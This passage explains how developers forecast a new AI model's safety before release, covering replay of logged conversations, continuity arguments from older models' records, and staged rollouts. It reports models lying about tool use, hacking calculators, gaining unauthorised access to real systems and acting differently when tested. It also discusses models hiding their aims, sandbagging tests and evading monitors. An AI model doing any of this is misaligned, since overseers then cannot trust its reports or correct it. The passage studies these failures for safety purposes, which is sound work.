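The forecast needs simple rivals. One is that the harm rate will stay the same. Another is that the agent's error rate will change but reviewers will catch the same share of mistakes. Here is a hypothetical example, with harms per 1,000 changes to the database:

| New version | Agent's error rate | Forecast if harm stays the same | Forecast if reviewers stay the same | Structural forecast | Observed |
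|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% → 4% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4% → 3% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3% → 2.5% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.5% → 2% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

In this example, the structural model has an average error of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for predicting no change in the harm rate and about 1.0 for assuming that reviewers stay the same. That last error is large because reviewers caught 90 per cent of the first version's mistakes but only 74 per cent of the fifth's. The structural model improves little on predicting no change, and four comparisons are too few to show that it's really better.

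The company also needs enough data to tell the forecasts apart. If each version made only 10,000 changes, about 50 would cause harm, and chance could move the observed rate by about 1.4 per 1,000 in either direction, more than the gap between any two forecasts in the same row. The share of mistakes that reviewers catch is easier to measure. With 400 planted errors per version, the company could estimate that share to within about four percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 90 to 74 per cent.

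An analyst who revises a model after a bad forecast can no longer test it on the version change that was forecast, because that change has now been used to build the model. Train's recalculation without walkers was a good way to find out what had gone wrong, but the resulting 6.3 per cent was not a forecast made in advance. It helps to set aside at least one version change until the model is final, and to report how many models the analyst tried.

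Suppose version 6 gets 1 per cent of its changes wrong. Earlier versions cut the error rate by 17 to 25 per cent, but this one cuts it by half, so the past tests provide little evidence of how reviewers will react. If they stay as careful as they were with version 5, there will be 2.6 harms per 1,000 changes, but if they stop checking altogether, there will be 10, almost twice the current rate. If version 6 can also use customers' credentials, which no earlier version could, the past tests provide no evidence about that risk.

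The company could begin by giving version 6 half of the work and leaving the rest to version 5, without telling reviewers which agent made each change. If the two halves are similar, reviewers will see mistakes in 1.5 per cent of changes, a cut of 25 per cent, which is just within the range the company has already tested. The company can then check the model's forecast again before giving version 6 the rest.

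## Replaying old conversations through a new language model

OpenAI now makes forecasts like these before it releases a language model and checks them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation. The old policy is the model already in use, the new policy is the model awaiting release, and the logs are conversations from ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

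1. The researchers pick user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. They call what remains a prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, another language model, the grader, checks every new reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
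5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method replaces only the last reply. The user's messages stay as they were, and so do the old model's earlier replies. In symbols:

forecast = average over old prefixes h of P(grader flags the new model's reply to h)

The rate after release is the same average, taken over the prefixes that arise once people use the new model. The developer doesn't need importance weights for the calculation, because they can run the new model instead of searching the logs for replies it might have written.

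Suppose a user asks the old model to tidy a folder, and it answers that it can't open files. The user then pastes three lines of text. A replay that starts from this second message shows the new model those three lines. In real use, the new model might have opened the folder, in which case the user would not have written the second message.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before the release,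 improved the method after it, and froze the revised forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

They compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right in 8 and the challenging prompts in 9.

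Three of the five cases that make up the gap between 12 and 7 concern extremism. The challenging prompts showed a failure rate of zero for extremism in every model, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The replay was right all three times, but on little evidence. If each replay used about 200,000 conversations, the published rates imply that the old and new models differed by about one flagged reply each time.

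Forecasting how large a rate will be is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the researchers predict the direction of change by replaying both models on the same prefixes, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Across 60 forecasts of size, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

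The correlation overstates how well the method works. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one release to the next. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

### The comparison with assuming no change

The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that the replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than an assumption of no change, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three.

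The rates below, per 100,000 replies, include some of the replay's best and worst forecasts:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviours largely determine the score. The results for lying about tools strongly favoured the replay, while those for fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted against it. Without the results for fabricated facts, the replay would have come out slightly ahead on average.

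An error in that same category had earlier made the replay look better. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The p-value was 0.20 before the correction, and the forecasts registered before the release gave 0.64. No version of the analysis supports the hypothesis.

The comparison with challenging prompts came out better, with p-values of 0.13 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the revised ones and 0.047 after corrections. The researchers made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

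Williams and colleagues say the hypothesis failed partly because the two models were similar. In categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay's forecast was closer to the real rate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 in the other categories. However, assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group.

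When a forecast is made, a developer sees only the predicted changes. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and in five of them the actual rate moved in the predicted direction. A large predicted change was therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the change would happen.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay implied that this behaviour would nearly disappear. Instead it became about three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

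To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. This splits the error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes / rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes)

In the first factor, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so a difference must come from the replay environment. In the second, only the prefixes differ. The errors from the environment and the prefixes can partly cancel.

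The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since addressed it. OpenAI sees it as good news that the largest errors came mainly from the environment, because it expects the environment to be easier to improve than forecasts of what users will ask.

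A developer can't calculate either factor before release, because both require the new model's real conversations. But it can replay the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 this way gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but its actual rate was 56.0. This suggested that the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 might also be too low, and GPT-5.4's actual rate was 63.4.

The published figures don't support correcting every forecast by scaling it by the old model's error. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with the necessary data, scaling would have made four forecasts more accurate and four less accurate.

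### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents, because each command depends on what the previous one returned. A session can contain hundreds of commands that read or change files, websites and databases. The developer usually can't restore them all to their original state, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

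- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that need no outside access
- a searchable database of earlier commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four; guessing would give 50 per cent. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also gave rates of misbehaviour close to those in the real sessions.

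These results show that the simulation works for sessions like the logged ones. The researchers note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. The simulated tools are a dynamics model, so they need coverage too. In a case like PocketOS, a copy of the code could not show that a storage volume held the live database or that its backups were stored close by. The simulator would have to find this out through its read-only access or guess.

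OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more recent use, in which GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity flags in simulated Codex sessions as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a replay

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Ordinary tests are easy to recognise, for example because they look like exam questions. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones.

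An ordinary safety test can overstate a risk, which is another reason to use real conversations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

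Replay may lose some of this advantage as models improve. In the simulated Codex sessions, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this awareness made Astra more careful, it partly explains why Astra had fewer flags.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations that users had with much older models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of them through five OpenAI models and compared the resulting misalignment rates with those in real use.

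The public WildChat data gave rough but useful forecasts. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues also tested, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also produced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the people in those conversations had never used GPT-5.1. It seems that much of the misbehaviour in ordinary chat depends on the model rather than on what its current users ask.

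That doesn't extend to work with tools. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents as in the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

Outside researchers also can't read the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether a model is being deceptive. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average forecast error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

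Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it rated as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because replaying everyday conversations reveals something about serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as making things up.

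### Coverage and rare failures

Replay relaxes the coverage condition more than the other two conditions for learning about a new policy from old logs. The logs don't need to contain any replies like the new model's, because the new model writes its own. For example, auditing GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5's old conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release, even though the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1.

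The logs must still contain the situations the new model will encounter. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A forecast from this sample may be wrong for those cases.

Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. In a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

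Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest prefixes and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a failure happens only in requests about live databases, which make up one conversation in 1,000, and occurs in one of every 10,000 such requests. Replaying 200,000 of them would produce about 20 failures. Multiplying the group's failure rate by its share of traffic gives the overall rate of one in ten million. This works only if the logs contain enough of the dangerous requests and someone knows which ones to look for.

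### Hidden confounding and the grader

Replay also removes the usual source of hidden confounding, because the researchers discard the old model's last reply and the grader judges the new model's reply directly. The method assumes that the replay includes everything the new model would receive in real use and that the grader can recognise harm from the conversation alone.

Simulated tools can reintroduce confounding. If people approved deletions only when a backup existed, every deletion in the database of earlier commands may have been harmless. A simulator that imitates those results will make deletion look safe even for an agent that ignores backups.

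The check after release can't show whether the grader recognises harm, because it uses the same grader. If the grader misses half of the model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. Graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. The researchers warn that future models may leave important steps out of this reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

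### Users who change their behaviour

Replay still relies almost entirely on policy invariance. It changes the model but holds users' behaviour fixed, which is the procedure Lucas criticised. It assumes that people will bring the new model the same requests, in the same proportions, and will have written the same messages earlier in the conversation. It also stops after one reply, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

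Changed prefixes caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, which is the best evidence that this assumption mattered little for GPT-5.4. But the researchers measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release, so users who slowly learned to trust the model with riskier work would barely have affected the result.

Rates varied from week to week even without a new release. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may account for some of the variation. Still, the comparison suggests replaying the most recent conversations instead of a long history.

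A larger jump in capability could change the prefixes much more. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations and 2 per cent of requests to operate live systems. If such requests make up 1 per cent of the old traffic, replaying that traffic gives a forecast of about 0.12 per cent. If users then discover that the new model is good at this work, and such requests rise to 30 per cent of traffic, the real rate will be 0.67 per cent. That is more than five times the forecast, even with a perfect replay environment and a perfect grader.

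Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what models can do. The replays from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring versions in the same product. If the old model couldn't work unattended for days, old chats will contain few requests to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed.

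## Using an old system's safety record to judge its successor

When old conversations are a poor guide to a new model's work, a developer can still argue that the new model is probably safe because it is similar to earlier models that did little harm in use. This is called a continuity argument.

Engineers used old systems' safety records to judge their successors long before language models existed. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions two such arguments that regulators accept. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified process for a medical device whose maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French law requires a railway to be at least as safe after any change as it was before. The paper quantifies how much evidence of safety a claim of "no worse" provides.

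### A new agent that is probably no worse

Suppose an old agent causes permanent data loss in one session in 10,000, and its record is so long that the company can treat this figure as exact. The company is 90 per cent confident that the new agent is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst expected failure rate that is consistent with these two beliefs. Let p be the old agent's failure probability and c the confidence that the new one is no worse. With probability c, the new agent fails with probability p at most. Otherwise nothing limits its failure probability, which could be as high as 1. Therefore:

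expected failure probability ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p at 0.0001 and c at 0.9, the limit is about 10 per cent, a thousand times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the company's doubt about the new agent. If the old agent had been perfect, the limit would fall only from 10.01 to 10 per cent, so more years of safe operation by the old agent would barely lower it. Raising the confidence c to 0.99 would lower the limit to about 1 per cent.

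Nobody expects a new agent to fail in every session. But a company that wants to rule this out needs evidence about the new agent, and even a few tests help a great deal. Littlewood and colleagues give a formula for the worst case after a system passes n tests. For the database agent, it gives:

| Test sessions without a loss | Limit on expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.38% |
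| 100 | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.0104% |

Passing ten sessions practically rules out an agent that always fails. The worst case is then an agent that fails just rarely enough to have a fair chance of passing. The limit never drops below 0.01 per cent, because the company has credited the new agent only with matching the old one. The tests also may not make the company more than 90 per cent confident that the new agent is no worse, because a worse agent may be only slightly worse, and then it is almost as likely to pass as one that matches the old agent.

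The table assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble real use.

### Why the old system's record makes a bad starting point

An analyst who is certain that the new agent is better than the old one might try a less pessimistic method. They could start with the range of failure rates that seemed plausible for the old agent, apply it to the new one, and update it with test results. Littlewood and colleagues show that this method is too optimistic once the new agent has passed some tests, even though its starting point looks cautious.

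Suppose a company thinks its old agent was equally likely to have a sound design, with a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, or a flawed one, with a failure rate of 10 per cent. The new agent has the same design, plus a patch that makes the flaw cause failures a tenth as often.

| | Failure rate if sound | Failure rate if flawed | Expected rate before tests | Expected rate after 100 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
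| Old agent's range | 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| New agent's true range | 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.28% |

An agent that fails in 10 per cent of sessions has almost no chance of completing 100 sessions without a failure, while one that fails in 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance. An analyst who applies the old agent's range of failure rates to the new agent will therefore conclude that a clean test has ruled out the flaw, when the patch has only made the flaw harder to find. The correct estimate is 27 times higher than the analyst's, although the new agent is never worse than the old one.

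### Evidence that a change was for the better

Manufacturers often describe a system as "proven in use" when it has worked well elsewhere. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, this counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. By that rule, Ariane 4's flights would not have counted as evidence for Ariane 5, which ran the same software on a different trajectory.

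Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find the rule understandable but arguably too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. They propose that an assessor give specific reasons to think the new situation is no worse and state how much doubt remains. Several of the reasons they discuss apply to a database agent.

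The strongest is an added safeguard. If the company keeps the old agent and adds an independent check that can block its commands, every loss under the new arrangement would also have been a loss under the old one. Some doubt remains because extra safety equipment occasionally causes failures of its own. (Reviewers might also relax once they know about the check.)

Fixing known faults is weaker evidence, since a fix can introduce a new fault. The company can estimate how often this happens from its earlier fixes. Better development methods are weaker evidence still, because they improve products on average, and any particular product may be an exception. The case for a more capable model usually rests on this last kind of evidence. Such a model also tends to be given new tasks and wider permissions, which change the environment as well as the system.

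Sometimes the old environment was riskier than the new one. Suppose bulk deletions cause a loss 1 per cent of the time and other commands 0.01 per cent of the time. In a test where 20 per cent of commands are deletions, the loss rate is 0.21 per cent. In live use, where 1 per cent are deletions, it is 0.02 per cent. An upper limit on the loss rate established in the test therefore also holds in live use, as long as each kind of command is equally risky in both places.

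Salako and colleagues also show that two statements of confidence can sound alike but support different conclusions. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the old agent is excellent, and is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Years of use then show that the old agent is excellent. If the 90 per cent applied however good the old agent turned out to be, the company can still be 90 per cent confident. But if it was an average over how good the old agent might be, all the doubt may have concerned the cases in which the old agent was excellent, since those are the hardest to match. In that case, the old agent's excellent record lowers the company's confidence in the new one to 80 per cent, because the 10 per cent doubt falls entirely within a possibility that had a 50 per cent chance.

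### The continuity argument in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used a continuity argument in several reports on whether its models might deliberately cause serious harm. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) extended its analysis to similar later models, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 has an appendix on the model's continuity with its predecessors. The news site SOFX reported that much of Anthropic's confidence in that model rested on this continuity.

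The fullest public statement of the reasoning is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview. It has five steps:

1. Earlier models could not reliably hide coherent harmful aims across heavy use, including in high-stakes situations.
2. If any of them had had such aims, Anthropic would therefore have expected to see warning signs.
3. It saw none after releasing them.
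4. Its way of developing models therefore tends to produce models without such aims.
5. It developed the new model in a similar way, so the new model probably lacks them too.

Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. It kept the argument because it judged that the parts of development most relevant to a model's aims were still similar enough. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

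Anthropic's analysis excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so its conclusion is narrower than "the new model is safe". An agent with no hidden aims can still delete a live database while trying to finish a task, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. The argument therefore offers little reassurance to a company that mainly fears accidents.

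The evidence is also weaker than the number of past conversations suggests. The fourth step is about the models a development process produces, so each model counts once, however many people used it. Suppose the process produced ten earlier models independently, and none had harmful aims. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 26 per cent of the models it produces could still have such aims. Anthropic doesn't rely on the record alone, which would be insufficient with so few models.

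### Whether anyone would have noticed

The second step matters most, because a clean record is informative only if bad aims would have left visible signs. Suppose there was initially a 10 per cent chance that the earlier models had harmful aims:

| Chance of noticing such aims | Chance of such aims after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

People will notice a model's aims only if the model can't hide them and someone looks in the right place. Anthropic later found a gap in its own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the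 cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts and announced them in July 2026. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz uses the first three cases to challenge the assumption that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. The August discovery strengthens the objection, because the fourth case was already in Anthropic's files, undiscovered, when it published both the Opus 4.6 report and the Mythos Preview update.

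The incidents are much better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about Claude's aims. They happened in tests, so they don't contradict the statement that released models showed no warning signs, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide what it does. Anthropic responded by searching much more widely. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. That search supports the third step better than the original monitoring did, at least for misbehaviour that involves reaching the internet. It can't show how quickly Anthropic would notice something it wasn't looking for.

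A model might also hide its aims by behaving well for many months after release, because it has decided it can't risk getting caught. Its good record would then be worthless as evidence of safety. Anthropic considers this possibility in the Mythos Preview update. It replies that models at the level of Opus 4.6 or below are very unlikely to have followed this strategy without some earlier lapse that gave it away, and that its limited examination of recent models' internal workings found nothing to suggest otherwise. The reply is reasonable for weak models, but it depends on the claim that such a model would have slipped earlier, which becomes less plausible as models improve.

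### How far similarity can stretch

Inferring that a new model is safe from older models' clean record works only if the older models were too weak to hide harmful aims and the new model resembles them. These conditions are in tension because keeping an aim steady across many tasks may take much the same abilities as concealing it. If so, the clean record shows only that the older models lacked those abilities, and it doesn't cover a model that has them.

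Small doubts build up over a series of releases, even if each release differs only slightly from the one before. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of preserving whatever kept the earlier model safe, the chance that it survives ten steps is 82 per cent. A developer that always compares a new model with its immediate predecessor may never notice how far its models have moved from the last one that clearly couldn't deceive anyone.

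Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with part of this problem. It first claims that the current models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The continuity argument is now one of four reasons for thinking that these models have no severe, unknown misalignment across a broad range of inputs. The other three are based on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct assessments of their behaviour. Anthropic considers such misalignment "very unlikely" given all four reasons together, but only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given any one of them alone.

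Combining the four reasons this way works only if they wouldn't all fail together. Suppose each would miss a serious problem 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it 0.16 per cent of the time. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a model can conceal its aims well enough to defeat all four, they all miss it just over 5 per cent of the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

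That makes the evidence for the first claim crucial. Mowshowitz says it comes from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. A model that was good at these things might deliberately do badly in the tests. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the report's limitations, and also the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale. Mowshowitz still thinks the first claim is probably true for now.

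Another of Mowshowitz's objections concerns misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, perhaps when the model is confident nobody is testing it or when it has a chance to gain a great deal. Anthropic treats this as a separate risk and is less confident that it is low. Millions of ordinary conversations would contain almost no evidence about this kind of misalignment, because they would provide so little coverage of the circumstances in which it appears.

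Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's claims pointed to a very low risk, but that Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" because of the added uncertainty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's verdict as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

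### A model that worked for longer than its predecessors

A developer can make a continuity argument about its tests as well as its models. It may trust its evaluations because they caught the important failures of earlier models, but that record is weaker evidence if those models did shorter tasks than the new one. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described a long-running model whose failures the existing tests had missed.

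Suppose a mistake becomes possible only after an agent's 500th command, when its notes on the original instructions have become incomplete. A million clean sessions of 100 commands each would contain no evidence about it. The tests would look as good as before because they would still catch the old failures. The only direct evidence would come from letting the new model work for long periods somewhere it can do little damage.

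### Replacing old evidence with new

A staged release gives a new system to a few users first and widens access as evidence builds. Anthropic released Mythos Preview inside the company, then to a small group of outside customers, and did not make it generally available. Each stage produces records of the new model's own behaviour, so the developer depends less on assumptions about how it resembles the old one.

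For the database agent, the company could begin by replaying old sessions through it, which would reveal common failures without exposing anyone. It could then allow the agent to work on a few databases with tested backups, and later on more important ones. Before each stage, it would decide how many sessions to run and how many losses it would tolerate. At 95 per cent confidence, the approximate numbers are:

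| Claim: loss rate is below | Sessions needed with no losses | With one loss | With two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The first column of session counts follows the 3/n rule. A trial that tolerates no losses is the shortest, but it will often reject a good agent. An agent whose true loss rate is 0.01 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of at least one loss in 3,000 sessions. If the company plans for 4,700 sessions and tolerates one loss, the chance of rejecting the same agent is only 8 per cent.

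The old record can shorten the trial if it justifies a definite starting belief. Suppose the company is already 90 per cent confident that the new agent's loss rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent. Under the cautious method that Salako and colleagues describe, it needs about 830 clean sessions to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If it starts only 50 per cent confident of that 0.01 per cent limit, it needs about 3,270 sessions, so a weak continuity argument saves no testing.

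The company should set the stopping rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away a loss and restart the count. An agent that loses data in one session in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 sessions without a loss. With five attempts, the chance of completing at least one without a loss rises to more than 20 per cent. A new trial is reasonable after a repair, but the company should report the failed trials too. Stopping the trial at the first loss also limits the damage. An agent that loses data in 10 per cent of sessions would be stopped after ten sessions on average.

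Within each stage, the company can assign sessions at random to the old or the new agent. If staff chose instead, they might give the new agent the easy jobs, which would make it look safer than it is. The probabilities can vary by type of session. For example, the new agent might get half the sessions on test databases and 5 per cent of those on live ones. As long as the company logs these probabilities, an analyst can reweight the results to match the mix of work expected after release. The company can also use the logs to help evaluate the next agent.

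Showing that a new agent is no worse than the old one takes many more sessions than showing that its loss rate is below a fixed limit. In the earlier example, where reviewers became less careful, the share of changes that caused harm rose from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The company would need about 86,000 changes from each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

Randomly assigning single sessions also hides part of how reviewers respond to the new agent. Reviewers who see work from both agents may stay alert because the old one still makes frequent mistakes. To learn how they behave when all the work comes from the new agent, the company has to assign whole teams to one agent or the other and wait for habits to settle. The number of teams then limits the comparison's precision, however many sessions each team completes.

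For the same reason, the company should treat each stage's records as old logs when it plans the next stage, especially if that stage gives the agent wider permissions.

### Harms that a staged release can miss

A stopping rule is useful only if the company can tolerate the loss that triggers it. If one failure would be catastrophic, the trial itself is dangerous. A company that would accept such a failure at most once in ten million sessions would need 30 million clean sessions to support a claim that the agent meets that limit, and the failure could happen in any of them. For harms of this kind, the company has to remove the agent's ability to cause them, or test it on an isolated copy of the system where its actions have no real consequences.

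Delayed harms make a trial look safer than it was. Suppose an agent sometimes corrupts records, and the damage takes 60 days on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. In a 14-day trial with sessions spread evenly, only about 11 per cent of the damage will be visible by the last day. If 3,000 sessions produce no visible loss, the company can claim only that the rate is below about 0.9 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent it could claim if all damage were visible immediately. Waiting longer before the next stage solves this if the company knows roughly how long the delay is.

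Several of the dangers Anthropic studies are delayed and hard to reverse, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupting the data used to train its successors. Starting with internal use keeps the model away from the public, but it doesn't make these dangers safer to test, because the model gets access to the developer's own code and training systems, where the damage would occur. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic says the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions the company was worried about.

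Some harms don't occur until many people use the system. A hundred agents that retry a failed backup every minute may cause no trouble, but 100,000 could overload the hosting company and stop everyone's backups at once. Attackers may also ignore a pilot with 50 customers but target a service with 50,000. Running a small trial for longer can't measure these risks. The company deploying the agent has to simulate the larger load, hire people to attack the system, and widen access slowly enough that it can still withdraw the agent when something new goes wrong.
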